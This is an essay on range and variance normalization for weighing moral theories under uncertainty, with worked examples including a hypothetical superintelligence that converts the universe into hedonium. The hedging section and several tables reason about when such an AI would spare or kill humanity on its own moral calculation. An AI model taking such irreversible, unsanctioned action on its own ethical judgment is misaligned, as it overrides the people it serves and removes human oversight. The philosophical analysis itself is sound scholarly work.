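# Range and variance normalization for agents with vast sets of options

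## Moral uncertainty and the need for a common scale

Range normalization and variance normalization are two methods for putting moral theories on a common scale, so that an agent unsure which theory is true can weigh them against each other. Economists faced the same problem earlier when they tried to compare how strongly different people want things. Both methods set the scale using the options that the agent counts. Range normalization makes the gap between the best and worst options equal under every theory, while variance normalization equalizes the spread of values across all the options. The methods behave in unfamiliar ways when the agent is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, whose options might include rebuilding most of the reachable universe.

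Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one ought to do that would remain even if one knew all the relevant facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who has £20 and can spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know exactly what the nets would do and still not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Her credence in each moral view is her degree of belief in it, a number between 0 and 1.

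Policies such as acting on whichever view Alice finds most probable are flawed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the problem with a medical case from Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, can prescribe drug A, which will relieve a minor skin complaint without curing it, or one of two other drugs, B and C. One of these is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but she cannot tell which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, then A has an expected value of 90, and B and C each have 0. Jill should prescribe A, even though she is certain it is not the best drug.

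Several philosophers extend the reasoning in Jill's case from uncertainty about drugs to uncertainty about morality. They propose maximizing expected choice-worthiness (MEC). An option's choice-worthiness on a theory is the net strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. Under MEC, the agent multiplies each option's choice-worthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory, adds up the products for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

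Suppose Sophie is 70% confident that animals have no rights and 30% confident that they do. She can order factory-farmed chicken or a vegetable dish. If animals have no rights, the chicken is slightly better because she enjoys it more, so it has a choice-worthiness of 1 and the vegetable dish has 0. If animals have rights, ordering the chicken is a serious wrong with a choice-worthiness of −10, and the vegetable dish still has 0. The chicken's expected choice-worthiness is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3, and the vegetable dish's is 0. MEC therefore recommends the vegetable dish, although Sophie thinks the chicken is more likely than not the better choice.

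### Why the unit matters

Multiplying every value on the no-rights view by 1,000 gives the chicken a score of 1,000 and the vegetables 0. This doesn't change the view, which still ranks the chicken above the vegetables and keeps the same ratios between differences in value. But the chicken's total is now 0.7 × 1,000 − 3 = 697, so Sophie should order it.

A moral theory on its own does not fix a unit. It can supply an ordering of options, including gambles over options. If the ordering satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, numbers can represent it, and differences within the theory can be compared. The step from C up to B is as large as the step from B up to A when B for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C. Any other set of numbers of the form k × value + c, with k positive, represents the same ordering equally well. MEC therefore also needs a claim about how large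 a difference on one theory is relative to a difference on another. Philosophers call the search for such claims the problem of intertheoretic comparison.

Comparing moral theories by a seemingly natural unit can go badly, even for theories as closely related as total and average utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of their well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by well-being per person. MacAskill and his co-authors quote a case from the philosopher Brian Hedden in which an agent can raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but doing so would halve average happiness. If average happiness starts at 1, total happiness rises by 6 billion, to 12 billion, and the average falls by 0.5. If one unit of average happiness counts for as much as one unit of total happiness, the agent should go ahead unless her credence in the average view exceeds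 99.9999999916%.

That choice of unit assumes that the two theories agree about worlds with a single person, where total and average happiness are equal. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, point out that one could as well assume agreement about worlds with 10^100 people. One unit of average happiness then equals 10^100 units of total happiness, and in Hedden's case a credence of one in 10^89 in the average view is enough to forbid the larger population. In both versions the verdict depends almost entirely on the unit rather than on the agent's credences. MacAskill and his co-authors report that Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord are nonetheless inclined to accept the dominance of the total view as a sound conclusion.

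Looking for a verdict the theories share does not help either. Utilitarians and prioritarians (who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off) agree that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so one might set the value of saving the second person equal on both theories. In MacAskill and colleagues' example, a drug gives each patient nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If the patients are 16, saving the second is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. If they are 64, it is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only about 0.54 to the prioritarian, so the exchange rate between the theories changes with the patients' age.

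Some pairs of moral theories probably have an obvious exchange rate, but many do not. For example, if two versions of utilitarianism differ only in whether animals count, it is very natural to hold that a human life matters equally on both. John Broome and others conclude that comparisons across theories are never, or almost never, possible, which seems too strong.

### Two scales built from the options

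Normalization replaces the search for a shared unit with a rule. Divide each theory's values by a scale factor taken from those values themselves, then apply MEC. With p_i for the credence in theory i and v_i(a) for the choice-worthiness of option a on that theory, range normalization gives

score(a) = Σ_i p_i × v_i(a) / (max v_i − min v_i)

where the maximum and minimum run over the option set, meaning all the options the agent counts, chosen or not. Variance normalization gives

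score(a) = Σ_i p_i × v_i(a) / σ_i

where σ_i is the standard deviation of theory i's values over the same set. Computing a standard deviation takes one further ingredient, a measure over options, which is the weight each option receives in the average. If all options are equally good on some theory, both scale factors are zero; the convention is to leave that theory's values alone, since they cannot affect the choice.

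MacAskill and his co-authors use a small example with two theories, each at 50% credence. The table adds the scores, and its variance column weights the three options equally.

| Option | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 | Score at face value | Score after range normalization | Score after variance normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.11 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 0.9 | 2.00 |
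| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 1.11 |

Without normalization, C wins only because theory 2's values happen to be written in numbers ten times larger. B wins under both normalizations, and it is nearly the best option on each theory. After normalization, multiplying either column of values by 1,000 would not change the result, because the scale factor would also be multiplied by 1,000.

### Equal say, and what a normalization is for

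Ted Lockhart proposed a form of range normalization for moral theories in 2000. Andrew Sepielli objected that it was arbitrary to equalize the distance from the worst option to the best rather than, for instance, the distance from the average option to the best. Lockhart had compared his rule to an election in which every vote counts equally, however strongly the voters feel. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues turn this idea into a test, the principle of equal say, which holds that theories in which the agent has equal credence should have equal influence over her decisions. They judge statistical rules by this test and offer formal arguments that variance normalization does best.

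The principle's own defenders raise an objection to it. We owe fairness to people. Ignoring a voter's ballot is unfair to her, but a theory has no interests to neglect. If very little is at stake in a decision according to some theory, we should represent it that way and let the theory count for little.

How serious this objection is depends on the purpose of the normalization, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three. The most ambitious is to state how theories really compare. For that purpose the objection seems to me too strong to answer, and the two versions of utilitarianism show why.

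Suppose the options are an empty world, a world of 100 humans, and a world of 100 humans and 800 animals, each animal counting half as much as a human. If only humans count, the values are 0, 100 and 100. If animals count too, they are 0, 100 and 500, and range normalization shrinks them to 0, 20 and 100. Someone who came to believe that animals matter would have to value human lives a fifth as much as before. MacAskill and colleagues take cases like this as evidence that no rule of this kind gives the true exchange rate, even though they favour variance normalization for other purposes.

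Normalization can also correct for fanaticism, in which a theory that the agent finds wildly improbable dominates a decision because the stakes on that theory are enormous. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine someone 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism, with the remaining 0.0001% on a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If saving a life is worth the same on both views, the prohibition counts for as much as 10^94 lives in her decision, and she may not lie even to save billions. Rescaling both theories prevents this. The drawback is that the agent knowingly departs from what she takes the real stakes to be, so the objection about fairness still has force here, and the case for rescaling depends on how bad fanaticism is.

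Normalization's remaining use, and the one with the strongest case, is to supply a common scale where none exists. If there is no fact about how the stakes of two theories compare, normalization cannot misrepresent them, so the objection that it does loses most of its force. The agent still has to choose, and it is reasonable to want a rule that favours neither theory.

### The hedging argument for sparing humanity

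In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers building a superintelligence that aims to do whatever is morally right and works out for itself what that is. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014) quotes the passage at length. If the right act is the one that yields the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might convert the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Everyone would probably die, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. Hedonium is one kind of optimized substrate, meaning matter arranged to yield the most value per unit of resource on some theory. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2021) suggests that some digital minds could be "utility monsters", Robert Nozick's term for beings who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than others lose by it.

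Bostrom replies with a compromise in which the AI converts everything except a preserve, say the Milky Way. A hundred billion galaxies would still be used to maximize pleasure, and humans would keep one. His example assumes that the pleasure-maximizing theory is true, so his preference for the compromise does not rest on moral doubt. He grants that anyone who wants the preserve does not give morality absolute priority.

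Moral uncertainty gives another reason for the same compromise. An AI that wants to act on moral truth but is unsure what it is would have some credence in a utilitarian theory (U) on which value grows in proportion to the amount of optimized substrate. Suppose it also has some credence in a protective theory (H) on which the survival of existing humans matters. Whether a superintelligence would have any credence in H is a separate question. Sparing existing humans gives up a tiny fraction of the value achievable on U and secures nearly everything at stake on H, so even a small credence in H appears to favour sparing them. A commenter on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015), a reading-group post about Bostrom's chapter, listed the AI's remaining moral uncertainty among the reasons for the preserve. In an open letter to future AI systems, Chakrabarti (2025) similarly appeals to the possibility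 of an undiscovered universal morality that values biological life, and says the cost of keeping Earth's ecosystem going is "likely tiny" beside the resources such a system would command.

The argument holds only if the sacrifice is small, and it might be large for at least two reasons. A post titled *the astronomical sacrifice dilemma* raises the possibility that colonizing the universe quickly is so valuable that it outweighs the welfare of everyone then living on Earth. If so, and if caring for them caused delay, the loss would be much greater than one galaxy. Another commenter on the reading-group post noted that some moral systems cannot coexist even in different galaxies, because one assigns negative value to what the other considers a good life. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, warns more generally that philosophers have drawn practical lessons from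 moral uncertainty too simplistically.

Häggström objects to the word "small". He argues that what happens in the other galaxies is the same either way, so the choice concerns only the Milky Way, where perhaps 10^24 beings would thrive instead of 10^45 even happier ones. By that count, creating the preserve would be far more immoral than any other act ever committed on Earth. He suggests that defending it by pointing to the galaxies already full of hedonium is like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He admits that he still shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve.

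Bostrom and Häggström disagree about which scale factors to divide the theories' values by. Suppose the AI has 1% credence in H and 99% in U. U is measured in happy beings, with 10^45 to a galaxy, and the survival of today's eight billion people is worth eight billion on H. If both theories are taken at face value, sparing humanity has an expected gain of 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million and an expected loss of about 10^45, so the hedging argument fails. Range normalization reverses this result when the options are to leave the universe as it is, convert all of it, or convert all of it except the Milky Way. The range of U is about 10^56, so sparing the Milky Way has an expected loss of 0.99 × 10^−11 on U and an expected gain of 0.01 on H. The gain is about a billion times the loss.

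That result depends on an option the AI does not intend to take. If "leave the universe as it is" is removed, the range of U shrinks to the value of the Milky Way alone. The preserve then brings a loss of 0.99 against the same gain of 0.01, and humanity dies. Since the scale depends on the options, the next question is how a vast set of options affects it.

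## Range normalization: how one extreme option rescales all the others

### From comparing people to comparing theories

Range normalization began as a way of comparing the preferences of people who want different things. Each person's best outcome is set at 1 and their worst at 0, with the others placed in proportion. Choosing the outcome with the highest total is what economists call the zero-one rule, which goes back at least to a 1959 paper by Isbell. Its supporters usually defend it as fair because nobody gains influence by feeling more strongly than others do, so even Nozick's utility monster counts for no more than anyone else.

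The economist Amartya Sen doubted that fairness singles out the zero-one rule. In a 1970 passage that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues quote, he observes that one could just as well set a person's worst outcome at 0 and the sum of their utilities over all outcomes at 1. This alternative also applies one formula to everyone, but it can give people's wishes different relative weights. Say Alice's three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10 to her, and Bob's are worth 0, 9 and 10 to him. The zero-one rule puts both of their best outcomes at 1. Sen's alternative divides Alice's numbers by 11 and Bob's by 19, so her best outcome scores 0.91 and his only 0.53.

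Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends the zero-one rule without appealing to fairness. He takes literally the view that a person's welfare is the extent to which the world matches their preferences. If Ira and Jill are each living through the worst outcome on their own ranking, the world matches neither's preferences to any degree, so Jill cannot be worse off than Ira. Anyone who insists that she is must have some other kind of welfare in mind. By the same reasoning, two people who each get their best outcome are equally well off. Fixing both ends determines the levels in between, provided that a bounded scale can represent the preferences. If the scale is unbounded, the distance to either end is infinite for both people and no comparison is possible.

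Hausman's scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, not only the options open to them. He concedes that this awkwardly makes people who are good at imagining bliss worse off. Say Jill's life is worth 10 to her on a scale from 0 to 20. She then reads a novel about paradise and conceives of a life worth 100. Her welfare drops from half of the maximum to a tenth, although nothing else about her life has changed. One reader objected that, if the rule covers all organisms, taking a bacterium from its worst state to its best would matter as much as doing the same for a human. Hausman treats such results as evidence against identifying welfare with preference satisfaction, but he keeps the rule as the correct way to compare preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail and that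 his test for a conception of welfare, if sound, would also undermine other plausible conceptions.

Even if Hausman is right about people, his defence does not apply to moral theories. The worst option according to one theory might be a minor lapse, while the worst according to another might be an atrocity, and the concept of choice-worthiness does not require the two to be equally bad. Anyone who applies the rule to theories therefore needs another justification, such as fairness or the lack of a better rule.

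Lockhart defended range normalization on grounds of fairness. Under his Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, an agent treats the highest degree of rightness available in a situation as equal across all theories, and does the same with the lowest. If all the available acts are equally right according to some theory, they count as maximally right on that theory. The principle applies to one situation at a time, so the agent builds a new scale for each decision.

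Sepielli objects that this is arbitrary, because Lockhart could have equalized the distance from the average option to the best. Sen raised a similar doubt about the zero-one rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have a good answer to both. Suppose there are ten options. On one theory, nine are worth 0 and the last is worth −10. On the other, the last is worth 10 instead. These theories are mirror images, so an even-handed method should give them the same scale factor. But the gap from average to best is 1 on the first theory and 9 on the second, so Sepielli's alternative gives the first nine times the weight. Sen's alternative has the opposite bias. The range is 10 on both theories, so range normalization treats them equally. This rules out the alternatives Sen and Sepielli named, but it does not show that the range is the best choice, because the variance is also the same for both theories.

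Sepielli's *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2006) raises the problem of unequal stakes against Lockhart. Sepielli's *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013) adds that the principle of equity makes the ranking of two acts depend on which other acts are available. This dependence makes range normalization behave oddly when the option set is vast.

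### How an option nobody would choose can reverse a decision

This example is invented. An agent has a credence of 0.6 in the utilitarian theory U and 0.4 in the protective theory H. Option *a* is worth 10 on U and 0 on H. Option *b* is worth 0 on U and 10 on H. Setting the worst counted option at 0 and the best at 1 on each theory makes the scores easy to read. This adds the same constant to every option's total, so it cannot change the ranking.

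With only *a* and *b* on the list, *a* scores 0.6 and *b* scores 0.4, and the agent chooses *a*. Then option *c* becomes available, worth −10^20 on U and −10 on H. Both theories rank it last, so it now sits at 0 on both scales. On U, *a* stays at 1, but *b* moves from 0 to almost exactly 1, because the gap of 10 between *a* and *b* is negligible beside 10^20. On H, *b* stays at 1 and *a* moves from 0 to 0.5. The totals are now 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 for *a* and 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 for *b*. The agent switches to *b*, although she has learned nothing new about *a*, *b* or which theory is true.

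The table gives this case and two others. In the first, the credences are swapped and the extra option *d* is catastrophic on H instead of U. In the second, the extra option is to convert everything into optimized substrate.

| Credence in U / H | Options counted | Range on U | Range on H | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | *a*, *b* | 10 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 | *a* |
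| 0.6 / 0.4 | *a*, *b*, *c* (U −10^20, H −10) | about 10^20 | 20 | 0.8 | 1.0 | *b* |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | *a*, *b* | 10 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 | *b* |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | *a*, *b*, *d* (U −10, H −10^20) | 20 | about 10^20 | 1.0 | 0.8 | *a* |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | *a*, *b*, conversion (U 10^20, H −10) | 10^20 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.4 | conversion, with 0.6 |

The mirror case shows that whichever theory has the extreme option loses influence over the ordinary choice between *a* and *b*. In the last row, conversion ranks first because it is the best option on the more probable theory, and it also reverses the order of *a* and *b*. If the agent later finds that conversion is impossible but keeps the scale she built with conversion included, she will choose *b*, though she would have chosen *a* if the idea of conversion had never come up.

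### Only the ratio of the ranges matters

A short formula covers all of these cases. Write p_U and p_H for the credences, R_U and R_H for the ranges, Δ_U for the amount by which *a* beats *b* on U, and Δ_H for the amount by which *b* beats *a* on H. Then *a* beats *b* when

p_U × Δ_U / R_U > p_H × Δ_H / R_H

which is the same as

R_U / R_H < (p_U × Δ_U) / (p_H × Δ_H)

In the first case the right-hand side is (0.6 × 10) / (0.4 × 10) = 1.5, so the agent chooses *a* as long as the range of U is less than 1.5 times the range of H. The ratio of the two ranges is 1 with two options and about 5 × 10^18 with *c* included.

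Adding a much less extreme option instead of *c*, worth −6 on U and 0 on H, is enough to make the agent switch, because the ranges become 16 and 10, a ratio of 1.6. The enormous number in *c* makes her credences almost irrelevant. With *c* on the list, *b* beats *a* unless her credence in H falls below about 2 × 10^−19.

An option that stretches both ranges in the same proportion does not change how the other options rank. If the added option is worth −10 on both theories, each range doubles to 20, their ratio stays at 1 and *a* still wins. If it is worth −10^20 on both, *a* still beats *b*, but by a minute margin. With more than two theories, multiplying every range by a common factor also leaves the ranking unchanged.

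The formula also predicts that adding *c* can reverse the ranking of conversion and *b*. If both *c* and conversion are on the list, the range of U doubles to 2 × 10^20, while the range of H stays at 20. With credences of 0.6 in U and 0.4 in H, the advantage of conversion over *b* is now 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on U, and its disadvantage on H is 0.4. So *b* wins by 0.7 to 0.6, even though conversion beat it comfortably without *c*.

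Adding duplicates, or options that lie between the existing extremes on every theory, has no effect, however many are added. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, counts this as an advantage. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* he compares five ways of normalizing, describes the zero-one method as the "dumbest" of them, and concludes that it has the best formal properties. He is less happy about what it measures, because it is not clear why the worst thing an agent could do should affect how she chooses among good things, and he suspects that this invites extortion.

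A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the method would let "extremely counterfactual counterfactuals" determine behaviour. Armstrong replied that the method uses the expected value of each policy the agent could follow, so an outcome the agent could bring about only with a tiny probability contributes only a tiny fraction of its value. This helps in ordinary cases but does little when the stakes are 10^20. Suppose *c* itself is out of reach, but some available option is just like *b* except for a one in 10^19 risk of bringing *c* about. That option's expected value on U is −10, so the range of U becomes 20 while the range of H stays at 10, and the agent switches to *b* as before.

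### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

These examples violate a property that voting theorists call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which is one of the conditions in the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* defines it as the requirement that the social comparison of any two alternatives depend only on how individuals rank those two. The other conditions are that the method for combining individual preferences can handle any coherent set of them, that it always yields an ordering and never a cycle, that it respects unanimous preferences (the Pareto condition), and that no one person's preferences always decide the outcome. Arrow proved that no method satisfies all of these conditions when there are at least three alternatives.

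Violating independence looks irrational at first. A diner who orders soup rather than salad, then switches to salad on hearing that there is also steak, seems confused. It also leaves the agent open to manipulation. If an adviser can add *c* to the agent's list, the adviser can decide whether she picks *a* or *b*, without ever having to provide *c*, since nobody will choose it. Another commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that listing every possible action is often intractable, and that an adversary may be able to exploit whatever list the agent does produce. If an agent keeps discovering new actions, its choice between two familiar options would depend on how far its search had got.

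Because of this failure, Lockhart's principle can also require an agent to knowingly choose a course of action that is worse than an available alternative on every theory in which she has any credence. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* reports this objection and attributes it to Sepielli. Suppose her credences in U and H are equal. On Monday she can do nothing (0 on both theories), accept a trade (U −10, H +1), or cause a disaster (U −1,000, H 0). The ranges are 1,000 and 1, so the trade scores 0.5 × (−0.01) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.495, and she accepts it. On Tuesday she faces the same situation with the theories swapped, and accepts again. If the values add up across days, she has lost 9 on U and 9 on H, and she would have lost nothing by declining both trades. This happens because she used a different exchange rate between the theories each day. It cannot happen within a single decision,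 where an option that is worse on every theory always scores lower, and the broad version of the method avoids it by fixing one scale for all decisions.

Armstrong states that no non-dictatorial normalization that respects the Pareto condition is independent of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the verdict on two options may depend only on the theories' values for those two. Each theory's unit is arbitrary, so any gap between two values can be rescaled to 1, which leaves only the information about which option is better on each theory. How much better it is can be measured only by comparison with a third option. A method that satisfies independence can therefore use only orderings, and Arrow's theorem then leaves only methods on which a single theory always decides. Following whichever theory the agent finds most probable is one such method, and it fails in cases like Jill's choice between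 drugs.

The argument would not apply to an agent who knew the true exchange rate between U and H, because her unit for comparing them would not depend on the options. Range and variance normalization both do without such a rate and take the unit from the options, so both violate independence.

Not everyone thinks that violating independence of irrelevant alternatives is a serious drawback. In economics, *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls it "an unfortunate idea" to impose the condition on ethical methods of aggregating preferences, and says that many others agree. This objection has a sound basis, because a third option can reveal how strong a preference is. If Alice ranks soup just above salad and both far above starvation, the ranking of starvation is evidence that she does not much mind whether she gets soup or salad.

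However, this defence only justifies looking at the whole of a theory when deciding how much a difference matters on it. The value of *c* on U was −10^20 both before and after the agent became able to bring *c* about, so she learned nothing from this change about the strength of the reasons for preferring *a* to *b* on U. The argument therefore supports a scale built from a fixed and wide set of options, not one that changes whenever a new option appears. A fixed scale has its own problems, one of which is the next objection.

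### When the universe turns out to be larger

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill object to a form of range normalization that sets the gap in value between the worst and best feasible futures equal for every theory. On a theory with no upper or lower limit on value, this gap grows in proportion to the affectable universe, the part that we could ever influence. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that this part is over a billion times larger than people had thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill call it absurd that someone weighing the same options, with the same known effects, would then have to give that theory less than a billionth of its previous weight.

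The formula above shows that the objection applies only if at least one theory has a range that grows more slowly than the others. If every theory in which the agent has credence is linear, so that attainable value grows in proportion to resources, the discovery multiplies every range by a billion, every ratio stays the same, and none of her choices changes. A theory with fixed limits on value meets the condition, and so does H. H may well treat saving two existing people as twice as good as saving one, but finding more galaxies does not add to the number of people now alive. For an agent divided between U and H, the discovery would therefore leave U with almost no weight in decisions about, say, malaria nets. A theory on which value grew with the square of the population would lose even more weight than U.

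One might defend this result as a sensible division of labour for an agent who will make decisions about distant galaxies. If nearly everything that matters on U lies there, she can follow U there and H at home, and do well on both theories. But an astronomer in the 1920s would never make such decisions, so U would lose its weight in every choice she faced and gain nothing in return. If the option set contains only what she herself can do, as Armstrong defines it, the astronomical news would not have changed her scale. The objection is therefore strongest against versions of the method that count futures far beyond the agent's control.

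Moorhouse and MacAskill's own numbers show that an extreme option can remove a theory's influence on decisions that don't involve that option. They split credence equally between three utilitarian views and give four futures the following values.

| Future | No limits on value | Limits above and below | Limit above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
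| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

A common-sense utopia is a society like ours without its glaring flaws and with plenty of what we now want. If all three views agree about the size of the gap between extinction and the best future, the utopia averages 0.533, so it is as good as a 53% chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. Range normalization instead divides the columns by 2, 2 and 10,001. The view that limits value only from above still has a third of the credence, but it barely affects choices between futures that are better than extinction. The utopia is then worth only a 40% chance of the best future. The agent becomes more willing to gamble with extinction because of a horrific future that neither the utopia nor the gamble involves.

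Range normalization can change which policy comes out ahead. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option, with a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and 5% each of eutopia and extinction, to an ambitious one, with a 70% chance of eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. When the views are scaled so that the gap from extinction to the best future is the same on each, the ambitious option comes out far worse than extinction, because even a 10% chance of dystopia is so bad on the view with no lower limit. Range normalization shrinks that view's values ten-thousandfold. If eutopia and dystopia are the best and worst feasible futures, the ambitious option then wins by 0.167 to 0.137.

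Sepielli described, without endorsing, a variant of Lockhart's principle that equalizes the best and worst *conceivable* options across theories. As Tarsney notes, this variant cannot compare theories that lack a best or worst conceivable option, and most forms of consequentialism lack them.

### The murderer at the door

The cosmology objection concerns a theory whose extremes change, but range normalization has trouble even when they stay fixed, because it ignores how the theory ranks the options in between.

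Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with a version of an old problem about lying. Sophie has 99% credence in a bounded form of utilitarianism, on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying to him. If she normalizes by range over everything she might ever do, lying is as wrong on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one, so she must tell the truth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that she would have to tell the truth even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%, which they find incredible.

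The same rule applies as in the choice between *a* and *b*. On the absolutist theory, a lie spans the whole range, so Δ / R is 1. Suppose Sophie's family has four members and saving a life is worth as much as one happy life. On the utilitarian theory, Δ / R is then 4 divided by 20 billion, or 2 × 10^−10. Sophie could lie only if her credence in absolutism were below about 2 × 10^−10. At 1% credence, she could lie only to save more than 200 million people.

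This happens because the absolutist theory sorts almost every act into two groups, the permitted and the forbidden, with little difference within each group, so any decision that involves a lie puts the theory's full range at stake. On the utilitarian theory, most decisions involve only a small part of the range, and the rest belongs to outcomes that Sophie will almost certainly never be able to bring about. A tiny credence in the ban on lying therefore dominates Sophie's decisions, which is the fanaticism that rescaling was supposed to prevent.

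Lockhart's principle gives a different verdict because it considers only the situation at hand. Sophie can lie or tell the truth, each theory has a range of 1 over those two options, and lying wins by 0.99 to 0.01. That is surely the right answer, but this version of the method also led the agent with the two trades to lose on both theories. The broad version would have kept that agent from the trades, but it forbids Sophie to lie. It sets each theory's scale using only the best and worst options, whereas variance normalization uses all of them. The broad version's scale would be the same whether the acts in between clustered at the ends, as they do on the absolutist theory, or in the middle, as they do on the utilitarian one.

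## Variance normalization: how rare options and duplicates change the scale

Variance normalization uses every option, so the agent must also choose a measure, meaning a set of weights on the options that add up to 1.

Suppose an official who is unsure between two moral theories can sign one of three agreements, *a*, *b* or *c*. Theory 1 values them at 1, 0 and 0, and theory 2 values them at 0, 1 and ½. Her credence is 0.55 in theory 1 and 0.45 in theory 2, and she gives each agreement a weight of one third.

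She begins with each theory's average value, or mean, which is 1/3 on theory 1 and 1/2 on theory 2. She then averages the squared distances from the mean to get the variance. On theory 1 this is (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) / 3 = 2/9, and on theory 2 it is (1/4 + 1/4 + 0) / 3 = 1/6. The standard deviations are the square roots, 0.471 and 0.408. Finally, she divides each theory's values by its standard deviation and multiplies by her credences. Agreement *a* scores 0.55 / 0.471 = 1.167, *b* scores 0.45 / 0.408 = 1.102 and *c* scores half as much as *b*, so she signs *a*. In symbols, with m(a) for the weight of option a and μ for the mean,

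σ² = Σ_a m(a) × (v(a) − μ)²

This is the narrow version, which covers a single decision. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer a broad version. They calculate the variance within each set of options the agent might face, average these variances weighted by the probability that she faces each set, and use the result to set one scale for every decision.

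### Four shapes of theory

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare methods by testing them on theories that spread their values in different ways. On a Bipolar theory, such as the absolutist ban on lying, options cluster at two levels. On an Outlier theory, such as Sophie's bounded utilitarianism, most options are roughly equal, but a few are extremely good and a few extremely bad. On a Top-Heavy theory, nearly all options are close to the best and a few are terrible, which happens when a theory sets a low ceiling on value and a very deep floor. On a Bottom-Heavy theory, nearly all options are close to the worst and a few are extremely good.

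They also propose two other measures of spread. The mean absolute deviation from the median is the average distance between an option and the middle option. The mean absolute difference is the average gap between two options picked at random. In the table, each shape has ten equally weighted options with values from 0 to 10, and the entries show the gap between the best and worst options after rescaling by each method.

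| Shape | Values of the ten options | Range | Variance | Deviation from median | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar | five at 0, five at 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Outlier | one at 0, eight at 5, one at 10 | 1 | 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Top-Heavy | one at 0, nine at 10 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Bottom-Heavy | nine at 0, one at 10 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 5.6 |

All four methods treat Top-Heavy and Bottom-Heavy theories alike, as they should. Range normalization gives Bipolar and Outlier theories the same gap between their best and worst options, which is why the ban on lying dominated Sophie's decisions. The other three methods make the gap smaller for Bipolar theories than for Outlier theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not think we can choose between these three by intuition.

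Variance normalization may let Sophie lie to the murderer, depending on the measure over her options. Suppose that a tenth of her options involve lying, and that the absolutist theory ranks every lie 1 below every other act. The absolutist theory's standard deviation is then √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so a lie is 3.33 standard deviations worse than any other act. On the utilitarian theory, saving her family of four is a gain of 4/σ standard deviations, where σ is that theory's standard deviation in lives. With 99% credence in utilitarianism, she may lie if 0.99 × 4/σ exceeds 0.01 × 3.33, so σ must be below about 119 lives.

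Even if most of her options differ by only a few lives, σ may be large, because the options at the theory's limits, plus or minus ten billion lives, also count. If these have a share q of the total weight, they alone contribute a standard deviation of 10^10 × √q, which exceeds 119 once q is above about 1.4 × 10^−16. Someone with Sophie's powers might reasonably put q below that, but an agent that could create or destroy ten billion lives could not.

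### Rare extremes

The same calculation applies to any theory with a few extreme options. Suppose a share q of the options has value M and the rest are near 0. The mean is qM and the variance is q(1 − q)M², so when q is small the standard deviation is about M√q. After normalization, an ordinary difference Δ becomes about Δ / (M√q), and each extreme option is about 1/√q standard deviations above the mean.

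The next table uses the stakes from the discussion of range normalization, with M at 10^20. The other options vary with a standard deviation of 10.

| Share of options at 10^20 | Standard deviation | Ordinary difference of 10, rescaled | Height of the extreme option, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^4 | 10^18 | 10^−17 | 100 |
| 1 in 10^10 | 10^15 | 10^−14 | 10^5 |
| 1 in 10^20 | 10^10 | 10^−9 | 10^10 |
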